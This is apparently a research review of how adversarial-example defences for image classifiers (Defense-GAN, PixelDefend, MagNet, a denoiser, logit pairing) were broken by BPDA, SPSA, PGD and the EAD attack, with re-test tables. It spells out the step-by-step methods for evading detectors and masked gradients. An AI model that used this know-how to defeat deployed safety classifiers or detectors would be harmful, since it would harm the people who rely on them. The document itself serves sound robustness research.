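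Attackers can get around vanishing and exploding gradients by optimising a different variable. Defense-GAN, an MNIST defence, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. It replaces each input with the closest picture G can produce and classifies that picture. Finding the closest picture takes many steps of gradient descent, and an attacker who optimised the input directly would have to differentiate through all of them. Athalye and colleagues instead searched for a z whose picture G(z) is close to the original digit but mislabelled by the classifier. If the defence always found the closest picture, it would return G(z) unchanged, so the attacker can differentiate through G and ignore the descent steps. This search succeeded for every image, with an average L2 change 1.46 times as large as an undefended network required.

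The real Defense-GAN only approximates the closest picture, though, and the approximation often changed these examples enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which fooled the real system on 45% of images. Defense-GAN is the one defence they only partly circumvented.

### Reported and re-tested accuracy

The table gives accuracy under attack before and after the re-test by Athalye and colleagues. An L∞ limit of 0.031 is about 8/255. For the image transformations, the limit applies to the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the image.

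| Defence | Dataset and limit | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (strongest) | ImageNet, relative L2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
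| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 47% | 47% |

Accuracy with Dhillon's random pruning also fell to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Dhillon and colleagues had evaluated it with a single step in the gradient direction, which is a weak test of a randomised network because the gradient comes from one random draw. For random resizing, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials, so the 0% doesn't depend on lucky draws.

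Masking also added nothing to defences that were robust for another reason. Adversarially trained networks kept about 50% accuracy at 0.031 without thermometer encoding and 30% with it. The encoded network had been trained against a weaker attack, designed to cope with the encoding, so its training did not include examples as strong as those in the re-test. PixelDefend combined with Mądry's training was no more robust than Mądry's training alone.

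The seventh masked method detects adversarial images by local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic of how far an image lies from its neighbours inside the network. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, but they had argued that it was hard to evade, because an adaptive attack with full access, designed to lower the statistic, never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack followed a bad gradient. The nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so moving towards the current ones is often the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues succeeded with an oblivious attack, which ignored the detector. They made adversarial examples that the plain classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

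### Warning signs

An oblivious attack should never beat a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues list five anomalies of this kind as signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
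- A larger limit doesn't increase the attack's success.

Each contradicts something that must be true of a good attack. For example, an attacker with no limit on how much they can change the image can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so the success rate has to reach 100%.

Several of the original papers showed one of these signs in their own results. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded network to 67% accuracy, while the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%. An attack with no distance limit fooled the most vulnerable version of Defense-GAN on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. In Song and colleagues' paper, a comparison network trained with FGSM kept 88% accuracy against FGSM at a limit of 2/255 and 91% at 8/255.

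Xie and colleagues found a related pattern when they made adversarial images on the plain Inception v3 and tested them on the randomised version. Accuracy was 52.4% under FGSM at 10/255 and 96.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a much stronger iterative method. The comparison is not exact, because the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change, while FGSM uses the full change allowed. They concluded that their defence was especially good against iterative attacks, but the results show only that very small changes fitted closely to one network stop working when the image is resized. An attacker who includes the resizing in the calculation produces changes that still work afterwards.

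The five signs give reason to suspect masking, but their absence proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not characterise every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues reported in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that it had nevertheless become common to treat them as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the signs miss some cases of masking and so aren't a conclusive test.

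### Attacking without gradients: SPSA

BPDA requires the attacker to find the faulty component and design a substitute for it. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which requires neither step. It estimates the gradient using only the scores that the whole defended model returns.

The attack minimises the margin J(x), which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means that the image is misclassified. The attack starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image and repeats these steps:

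1. Draw n random patterns v₁, …, vₙ. Each pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value at random.
2. For each pattern, submit two images, x + c·vᵢ and x − c·vᵢ, where c is a small number, and record the two margins.
3. Turn the difference into a slope estimate for every pixel: gᵢ = vᵢ · (J(x + c·vᵢ) − J(x − c·vᵢ)) / (2c).
4. Average the n estimates and move x a small distance in the direction that lowers the margin.
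5. Pull x back into the perturbation set if it has left it.

The difference between two margins is a single number, but it can provide an estimated slope for every pixel. Suppose there are only two pixels, with true slopes 3 and 1. The pattern (+1, +1) gives a scaled difference of 3 + 1 = 4, and so the estimate (4, 4). The pattern (+1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, and so the estimate (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, 1), the true slopes. In general, each pixel's estimate is its own slope plus the other pixels' slopes with random signs, and these extra terms cancel out in the average as n grows.

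SPSA can succeed where the exact gradient fails because c is not infinitesimal. In the one-dimensional example used earlier for FGSM, the loss changes by δ − 0.1·sin(20δ), and the slope at the original image is −1 although the loss rises overall. The slope estimated from two points at distance c on either side of the image is 1 − 0.1·sin(20c)/c. For c = 0.01 this is about −0.99, which is as misleading as the gradient. For c = 0.15 it is about +0.91, because the two points lie beyond the ripple. The same applies to a staircase function such as rounding, where the slope is zero on every stair but the slope estimated from two points several stairs apart is positive.

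The attack requires a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns per step and up to 100 steps, so a single image could require more than 800,000 evaluations of the model. They tested the effect of smaller budgets on an undefended ResNet-50, at an L∞ limit of 2/255. The network's accuracy under attack was 29% with 256 patterns per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. Under a rival attack called ZOO, which estimates slopes one pixel value at a time, accuracy was 72% at the smallest budget and 10% at the largest. A black-box attack with too few queries can therefore make a fragile network look robust, just as a poor gradient attack can.

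### What Uesato and colleagues found

The re-tests used standardised conditions, so their starting figures differ a little from those in the original papers. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 defences and 2/255 for the ImageNet ones.

| Defence | Original type of attack | New attack | Attack that produced the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
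| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing (ImageNet) | 36% | about 1% | Gradient, averaged over random draws |
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |

The re-tests used SPSA for the two defences with no usable gradient: JPEG compression, because it involves rounding, and PixelDefend, because of its long chain of stages. The other two defences have computable gradients, so ordinary gradient methods were enough when applied to the complete defended model.

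All four original figures came from attacks on something other than the defended model. For JPEG compression, PixelDefend and the denoiser, the testers made adversarial images on the undefended classifier and passed them to the defended one. For random resizing, they attacked a stand-in with 21 fixed patterns. Xie and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both stated what their attackers knew. Guo and colleagues called their setting gray-box, meaning that the attacker has the classifier's parameters but does not know about the defence. But such a score depends on how closely the attacked model resembles the defended one, and it can fall anywhere between zero and the accuracy on unaltered images.

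PixelDefend is the most informative of the shared cases. Song and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy under attack for a plain ResNet at 8/255, while Uesato and colleagues measured 75% with a somewhat different implementation and a different attack. The two re-tests then gave similar results, 9% with BPDA and about 10% with SPSA. BPDA used detailed knowledge of the defence and SPSA used only its output scores, so either result is unlikely to be an accident of method. The SPSA figure is rough, because the attack was so slow that Uesato and colleagues could run it on only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. They also suspected that a longer search would find more errors.

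Uesato and colleagues also tested the detection half of Song's proposal. Song and colleagues had found that adversarial images usually have a low probability under the PixelCNN, so a threshold on this probability can flag them. Uesato and colleagues confirmed this for an attacker who ignores the detector. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of natural images caught 99.7% of adversarial ones. They then added the PixelCNN's probability to the attack's objective, so that PGD looked for images that were both misclassified and probable. The same threshold caught none of these images, to which the PixelCNN assigned even higher probabilities than to the natural images they came from.

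### The contest winner

The denoiser had the best black-box record of any defence in either audit. It won the defence track of Google Brain's 2017 contest for NIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images, with L∞ limits between 4/255 and 16/255. The attacks had to work without querying the defences or knowing their internals. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks that ran without errors. Judging by the published totals, 145 of the 156 attacks did.

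Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, explain how the winning method works. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned image x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel. Liao and colleagues found that this removed most of the visible noise but hardly helped the classifier, because the little that remained grew from layer to layer until it changed the label. They therefore trained the denoiser to match what the classifier computes from the two images:

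Loss = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where f_l is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. At 16/255, in what they called a white-box test, the pixel-matching denoiser had 13.8% accuracy and the guided one 69.2%. With no denoiser, accuracy was 14.4%.

The denoiser's designers acknowledged in a footnote that their white-box attacks were really oblivious ones, in which the attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the denoiser in front of it. But the denoiser is a neural network with a well-behaved gradient, so an attacker who knows about it can treat the two networks as one. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran standard PGD through the pair. At 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the system give any label they chose for every image. Uesato and colleagues had already reached 0% at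 2/255. The denoiser didn't mask its gradients, so a conventional white-box test would have revealed the problem.

Testing only with black-box attacks therefore misled people here, and the contest results contain a hint of it. The organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most:

| Entry | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
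| Guided denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing with ensemble adversarial training | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Best entry by worst case | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training alone (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

At least one attack thus fooled the winning defence on almost nine images in ten without any access to it. Most of the submitted attacks were far weaker, so the average obscured its result. The last row is the network from Tramèr and colleagues that had led the opening round. They released it publicly after that round, so other teams could run white-box attacks on it, and the winning untargeted attack included it among the eight networks on which it built its images. Its fall to 56th place shows how much a black-box score can depend on what attackers have access to.

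The value of the contest result depends on the attacker one has in mind. Liao and colleagues argued that black-box attacks are more likely in practice. Kurakin and colleagues knew that defences that clean the image fail against white-box attackers, but still considered the denoiser evidence that such defences can work against black-box ones. The attacks in their contest also came from independent teams with a reason to succeed, which is a better test than attacks chosen by the defence's own designers. Athalye and Carlini replied that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present and try to get around it. They thought even a black-box threat model should keep only the exact parameters secret. In their experience, schemes that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box ones too.

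*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, published in 2025, still describes a model with this denoiser as more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, even though the white-box claim had already been refuted.

### Where the white-box score held

The two audits also contain the best early evidence that a white-box score can be trusted. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the figures reported for Mądry's adversarial training or for the related cascade method. The cascade method's designers had reported only 16% accuracy, at a perturbation limit where Mądry's training kept over 70%, because they had tested it with a strong iterative attack. Mądry and colleagues had tested for all five warning signs before publishing.

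Uesato and colleagues looked for masking in a network trained by Mądry's method and found almost none. SPSA did worse than PGD on that network and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Using both attacks would have lowered the accuracy only from 47% to 46.8%. For PixelDefend, by comparison, SPSA lowered the accuracy by about 65 points.

They also compared the attacks image by image, using the final margin instead of just counting errors. The two attacks reached similar margins on nearly every image, and SPSA found a clearly worse point on very few. This is stronger evidence than a close match between two averages, which could occur even if the attacks failed on different images.

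The results also matched what Uesato and colleagues had expected. Their rule was to ask whether the original attack would have found adversarial examples if any existed. For the four defences in the table above, the answer was no, because the attack either had no gradient to follow or was aimed at a different model. They had no such reason to doubt adversarial training with PGD. Five hand-picked defences are a small sample, but the rule can be applied without a new attack, by carefully reading how the original one worked.

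### Adversarial logit pairing

A differentiable model with no random component can still defeat a white-box test if the attack stops too early. In March 2018, a month after the audits, Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing for ImageNet. Logits are the raw scores that a network assigns to each class before it converts them to probabilities. The method adds a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the distance between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version:

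Loss = J + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x_adv)‖²,

where J is the usual adversarial training loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack. Their own version of PGD training, without the penalty, had 3.9%.

The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Reaching the edge of the ball takes eight such steps even in a straight line, so the attacks had little opportunity to change direction. All of them were also targeted, which made them easier to defend against than untargeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because many ImageNet classes are nearly alike, and confusing two breeds of dog is not a serious error.

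In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (July 2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its evaluation code ran the attack for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 was enough to lower accuracy considerably. Their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps or until it stopped improving, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

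Plots of the loss around individual images showed why the extra steps mattered. Near some images, the trained network's loss surface was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to find adversarial images there, but at 16/255 both networks ended at roughly 0% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the method's training objective differs from Mądry's. It trains on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones and uses targeted attacks during training, so it does not minimise the worst-case loss.

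Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Their paper describes an Inception v3, while Engstrom and colleagues tested a residual network. The re-test therefore left the 27.9% figure unconfirmed but did not directly refute it.

A third group, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, concluded in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (October 2018) that adversarial logit pairing may provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its designers had claimed. Two variants from the designers' paper need less computation. One pairs the logits of unrelated clean images, and the other simply keeps all logits small. Both provided no robustness and only made the gradient search harder. The group also found that the result of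 a PGD test depends heavily on its settings, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was from the name of the attack alone.

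## MagNet: a defence that failed when the attack measured change differently

The two audits of February 2018 kept to each defence's fixed distance limit and mostly succeeded by searching better. In May, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) changed how the attack measures the size of the change to an image. MagNet had blocked nearly all examples from a leading L2 attack, but it let most examples through when the attack also penalised L1 distance. An earlier break of MagNet shows that the L2 test had missed errors too, so this may not be purely a scope failure.

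### The detector and the reformer

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, left the classifier unchanged and put two components in front of it. Both use an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output through a simpler internal representation. Meng and Chen trained it without adversarial examples, so it should copy ordinary images well and unusual ones badly.

The detector measures the reconstruction error,

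E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖,

where AE(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x. It rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of unaltered validation images. For CIFAR-10 they added two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with its probabilities for AE(x), using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. These can catch an adversarial image that the autoencoder copies closely but the classifier then labels differently.

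An image that passes the detectors goes to the reformer, which gives the classifier a reconstruction, AE(x), instead of x. The reconstruction should lie closer to the training data and no longer contain a small adversarial change. Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as blocked if MagNet either rejected it or labelled it correctly.

Meng and Chen assumed an oblivious attacker, which they called "blackbox" and which *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) calls a "zero knowledge" adversary. They did not claim that MagNet was secure against white-box attacks. When they gave an attack access to the reformer, every example the attack produced fooled it.

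The main test in the MagNet paper used ten attack settings each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, covering L0, L2 and L∞ but not L1. MagNet blocked over 99% of adversarial examples in nine of the ten MNIST settings, and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. Some of these settings were very easy to defend against. The FGSM attacks on MNIST used L∞ limits of 0.005 and 0.01, compared with the usual 0.3, and the undefended network stayed above 90% accuracy.

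The most demanding test varied the strength of the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x′), −κ ).

Here Z_i is the logit for class i, y is the correct label, and c balances the two terms. The second term keeps falling until the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one by κ, the "confidence". At κ = 0, the classifier only just gets the image wrong. A higher κ requires a larger change to the image, which is more likely to fool other models too. Meng and Chen reported that MagNet blocked over 99% of these examples on MNIST at every κ from 0 to 40, and over 80% on CIFAR-10 at every κ from 0 to 100. They acknowledged that the attacks might not have been powerful enough.

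### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to the same objective:

minimise c·f(x′) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

Statisticians call this mixture of L1 and L2 penalties an elastic net. The number β sets the weight of the L1 part, so β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack.

The two penalties lead to different kinds of change. The squared L2 penalty for changing a pixel by δᵢ grows at the rate 2|δᵢ|, which is almost zero for a tiny change, so the attack can change a great many pixels slightly. The L1 penalty adds a constant rate of β, even for the smallest change, so the attack changes a pixel only if doing so helps enough to outweigh the added penalty.

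The L1 penalty has no derivative at δᵢ = 0, so EAD handles it separately. EAD first takes a gradient step on the other two terms, which gives each pixel a provisional value zᵢ. A "shrinkage" step then returns the pixel to its original value xᵢ if zᵢ differs from it by β or less. Otherwise, the step moves the pixel from zᵢ towards xᵢ by β and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

This is one shrinkage step on three pixels with β = 0.1:

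| Original | After gradient step | Change | After shrinkage | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.35 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The L1 distance falls from 0.71 to 0.45, and only two pixels still differ from the original. With β = 0, all three changes would have remained. EAD repeats both steps many times, and a pixel at its original value changes only if a single gradient step moves it by more than β. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that strongly affect the label.

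EAD finds many images that fool the classifier during its search and returns one of them. The "elastic-net rule" selects the image with the smallest combined penalty, and the "L1 rule" selects the one with the smallest L1 distance. On undefended MNIST networks, EAD with the L1 rule had a lower average L1 distance than the L2 attack (14.11 compared with 22.46) but a higher average L2 distance (2.21 compared with 1.97).

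EAD's examples also transferred better than the L2 attack's. Chen and colleagues made examples on an undefended MNIST network and tried them on a network with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier one. EAD's best success rate was nearly 99%, compared with about 88% for the L2 attack. An oblivious attack on MagNet also depends on transfer, so this was a reason to expect EAD to do well there. Two of EAD's designers also used it against Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network.

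Newer L1 attacks have since overtaken EAD. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares 102 implementations of gradient attacks, ranks it fifth among L1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its performance also depends on the implementation. The version in the ART library was among the five worst L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 and failed on about 15% of images even with no limit on the size of the change.

### Results against MagNet

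Lu and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset. They made adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet. They varied κ in steps of 5 over the ranges Meng and Chen had used, and tried four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. At its best setting, EAD got 90.2% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST, compared with 10% for the L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.8% and 52%.

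*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, by an overlapping group (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), gives the results by confidence level. The table shows the share of examples that MagNet blocked, with β = 0.1 and the elastic-net rule for EAD.

| Dataset | κ | L2 attack | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% |
| MNIST | 5 | 94.6% | 26.6% |
| MNIST | 15 | 90.0% | 9.7% |
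| MNIST | 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 97.3% | 90.4% |

MagNet is weakest against attacks of medium confidence, which change the image too much for the reformer to undo and too little for the detector to flag. Meng and Chen had seen this dip in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and called it a window of opportunity for the attacker. Under EAD the dip is much deeper, and on MNIST it extends to the highest confidence tested.

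Lu and colleagues also built stronger versions of MagNet, following suggestions from Meng. One adds the two divergence detectors to the MNIST defence, which had lacked them. Another gives the autoencoder's layers 256 filters instead of 3, so that it copies images more accurately. These are EAD's best success rates against each version:

| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
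| With divergence detectors | 55.6% | (in the default) |
| With 256 filters | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| With both | 66.3% | (same as 256 filters) |

The extra detectors helped considerably. The larger autoencoders blocked more of the L2 attack's examples on both datasets but let more of EAD's through. A designer who tuned MagNet against the L2 attack alone would have mistaken the larger autoencoders for an improvement.

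Lu and colleagues also tested whether MagNet was vulnerable because its autoencoders had learned to minimise squared error, which is an L2 measure. They trained new ones to minimise absolute error, but EAD still bypassed the defence. Hsu and colleagues tried another detector, based on how much information the classifier's outputs for x and AE(x) share. At κ = 15 it raised the percentage of EAD examples blocked on MNIST from 9.7% to 41.8%, but it improved the CIFAR-10 results by at most 3.8 percentage points.

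### How much the distance measure explains

These success rates come from a weaker MagNet than the one Meng and Chen described. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the published results, even with the published training settings, and tested a version they trained themselves. At worst, it blocked 90.0% of the L2 attack's examples on MNIST and 48.0% on CIFAR-10, where Meng and Chen reported over 99% and over 80%. The original might also have resisted EAD better. The gap between the two attacks is more reliable than either rate, because Lu and colleagues tested both attacks on the same copy. The gap also persisted in the MNIST version with divergence detectors, which blocked over 96% of the L2 attack's examples at every confidence level but let through up to 55.6% of EAD's.

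EAD also made larger L2 changes. At the settings with the highest success rates, its successful examples had an average L2 distance of 2.80 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.48 and 0.13 for the L2 attack. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gap in success rates, because raising κ also enlarges the L2 attack's changes, yet MagNet blocked more of that attack's MNIST examples as κ rose above 15. But size probably explains some of it, because with β = 0.001 and the elastic-net rule, EAD's average L2 distance on MNIST was 2.17 and its success rate was only 46.2%. Lu and colleagues did not give both attacks the same L2 limit, as a fair comparison would.

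Their L1 figures can't settle the matter. In seven of the eight EAD rows for MNIST, the reported L1 distance is smaller than the L2 distance, for example 0.433 and 2.803. This is impossible for the ordinary distances, since

(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂² + ….

In Chen and colleagues' own MNIST tests, EAD's average L1 distances ranged from about 6 to 31. The column must therefore be wrong or show some other quantity, so it isn't evidence that EAD's changes were small in L1.

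An earlier attack on MagNet, described in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), used L2 distance alone. It assumed a gray-box attacker, who knows how MagNet works but not the parameters of its autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, then searched for changes that would fool the classifier whichever of the 32 reformers processed the image, while keeping every detector's score below its threshold. The examples transferred to a separately trained MagNet and produced the attacker's chosen label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Their average L2 distances were 2.25 and 0.45, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on the undefended classifiers.

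Meng and Chen also ran a gray-box test, in which MagNet picked one of eight autoencoders at random and kept about 80% accuracy. They removed the detectors for this test and built each attack against a single autoencoder, so an attack succeeded mainly when MagNet picked that one. Carlini and Wagner avoided this weakness in the attack by targeting many autoencoders at once.

The original L2 test attacked the undefended classifier and rarely found MagNet's errors, even though they existed on MNIST at an average L2 distance of 2.25, closer to the original images than EAD's average of 2.80. Meng and Chen had also set no distance limit that would exclude EAD's examples. EAD's L1 penalty may therefore have mattered more for finding changes that survive the defence than for measuring their size differently. Lu and colleagues added the finding that the attacker doesn't need to know MagNet exists.

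Later tests of MagNet's detectors, run without the reformer, also give little reason to think that L1 changes are especially hard to detect. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a detector scores an adversarial image higher than a natural one, where 50% is chance. With the standard attack loss, the average on MNIST was 98.2% for L1 attacks and 90.6% for L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 49.8% and 52.3%, so the detectors were nearly useless against both. The attacks were not matched in size, and none was EAD.

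The same group's work on another detector is similarly mixed. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (March 2018), Lu, Chen and Yu tested the LID detector, which Athalye and colleagues had evaded with high-confidence examples. They trained it on the same attack and confidence level it would face, which favours the defender. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, it caught 89.2% of the L2 attack's examples but only 42.9% of EAD's under the elastic-net rule. At κ = 20 the difference had disappeared (43.2% and 46.9%), and on MNIST there was hardly any difference even at κ = 0. Under the L1 rule, which selects for small L1 distance, the detector caught 64.7% of EAD's CIFAR-10 examples at κ = 0, more than under the elastic-net rule.

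## The MNIST model of Madry and colleagues under other distances

Unlike MagNet's designers, Mądry and colleagues claimed that their adversarially trained MNIST network could withstand white-box attacks, at an L∞ limit of 0.3, and the claim has held up. However, other researchers soon showed that small changes outside the L∞ ball make the network misclassify images, and that gradient attacks, which search the ball well, miss most of these changes.

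### The claim of 2017

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" adversary among attacks that use only gradients, mainly because the losses from its 100,000 restarts clustered tightly. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the L∞ ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°, so the restarts had reached many different maxima with nearly equal loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network trained to resist PGD would withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". But every run had stayed inside the L∞ ball, so the evidence supports the conclusion only for attacks within it.

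The network of Madry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack, and they invited others to find stronger attacks in the *mnist challenge* (2017). They published the training code but kept the network's weights secret until October 2017. The best transfer attack left 92.76% accuracy. After they released the weights, their own PGD attack with 50 restarts left 89.62%. The best later entry, from August 2021, left 88.00%, only 1.62 percentage points lower after almost four years of new white-box attacks.

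The 2017 paper also includes a short test under L2 limits. The network still had "quite good accuracy" against PGD at an L2 distance of 4.5, although Mądry and colleagues noted that changes this large could confuse even a person. High accuracy against such large changes was a reason to doubt the attack's strength.

Robustness at L∞ 0.3 also implies very little about L2 robustness. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) derives a theoretical upper limit of 8.4 for the L2 robustness of such a network, but L2 robustness is guaranteed only up to 0.3, because a larger change to a single pixel leaves the L∞ ball.

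### Transferred examples without the L∞ limit

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) drops the contest's limit of 0.3 per pixel, which it considers unrealistic. Sharma and Chen took 1,000 test digits and chose a random wrong label for each as the target. They made adversarial examples on three undefended networks of the same architecture, then tested them on Madry's network. Their main attack was EAD, the elastic-net attack that later bypassed MagNet. In the table, κ is the minimum confidence set for the attack, and the distances are averages over the successful examples.

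| Attack | κ | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| EAD | 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| EAD | 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 attack | 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 attack | 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| PGD, best setting | – | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.60 |

EAD's 98.5% success rate is impressive for an attack with no access to the target's weights. But in nearly every successful image at that setting, at least one pixel changed almost fully from black to white or from white to black. The result therefore matters only if the altered digits still count as little changed. Sharma and Chen argued that they do, and that L∞ is a poor measure of visible change. They supported this with sample images but did not test human readers.

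*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives distances between real digits that help in judging these changes. Goodfellow left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. Among the remaining digits, the closest pair with different labels in L2 was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart, and the closest in L1 was a 7 and a 9, 19.9 apart. The average L1 distance in every row of the table is larger than 19.9. The changed digits may still be readable, because readability depends on where the ink changes as well as how much, but the distances alone can't establish this. EAD's changes were smallest at κ = 10, where it succeeded on 27.4% of images.

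Goodfellow used the same comparison to defend the L∞ limit. Random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel left a 4 recognisable but moved it by an L2 distance of 4.8, which is more than the distance between that other 4 and its 9. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker change the digit. The L∞ limit of 0.3 allows the noise but stops an attacker from drawing or erasing a stroke. He agreed, however, that the network's robustness "holds only within" the L∞ ball, and he regarded all such limits as tools for basic research that don't describe real attacks.

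Sharma and Chen also tried to train the network at larger limits, in steps of 0.1. Training failed at 0.4 and above, where accuracy even on unaltered digits was 10% to 11%, about what a network scores by giving every image the same label. The contest's limit was the largest of the ten they tried at which the method worked.

### Searching for the smallest change

In May 2018, Schott, Rauber and colleagues largely avoided the dispute over large changes by looking for the smallest change that causes an error (*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*). For each distance, they ran many attacks and kept the smallest such change found for each image. The attacks included ordinary gradient attacks, versions that estimate the gradient from the model's scores, transfer attacks and decision-based attacks.

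They reported the median distance to an error as well as the accuracy at a fixed limit. An image that the network already gets wrong counts as distance zero, and a failed attack counts as infinite distance. The median is therefore the limit at which accuracy falls to 50%. These are results for L2, with accuracy measured at a limit of 1.5:

| Attack | Mądry's network: accuracy | Median | Undefended network: accuracy | Median |
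|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | 88% | 4.8 | 13% | 1.1 |
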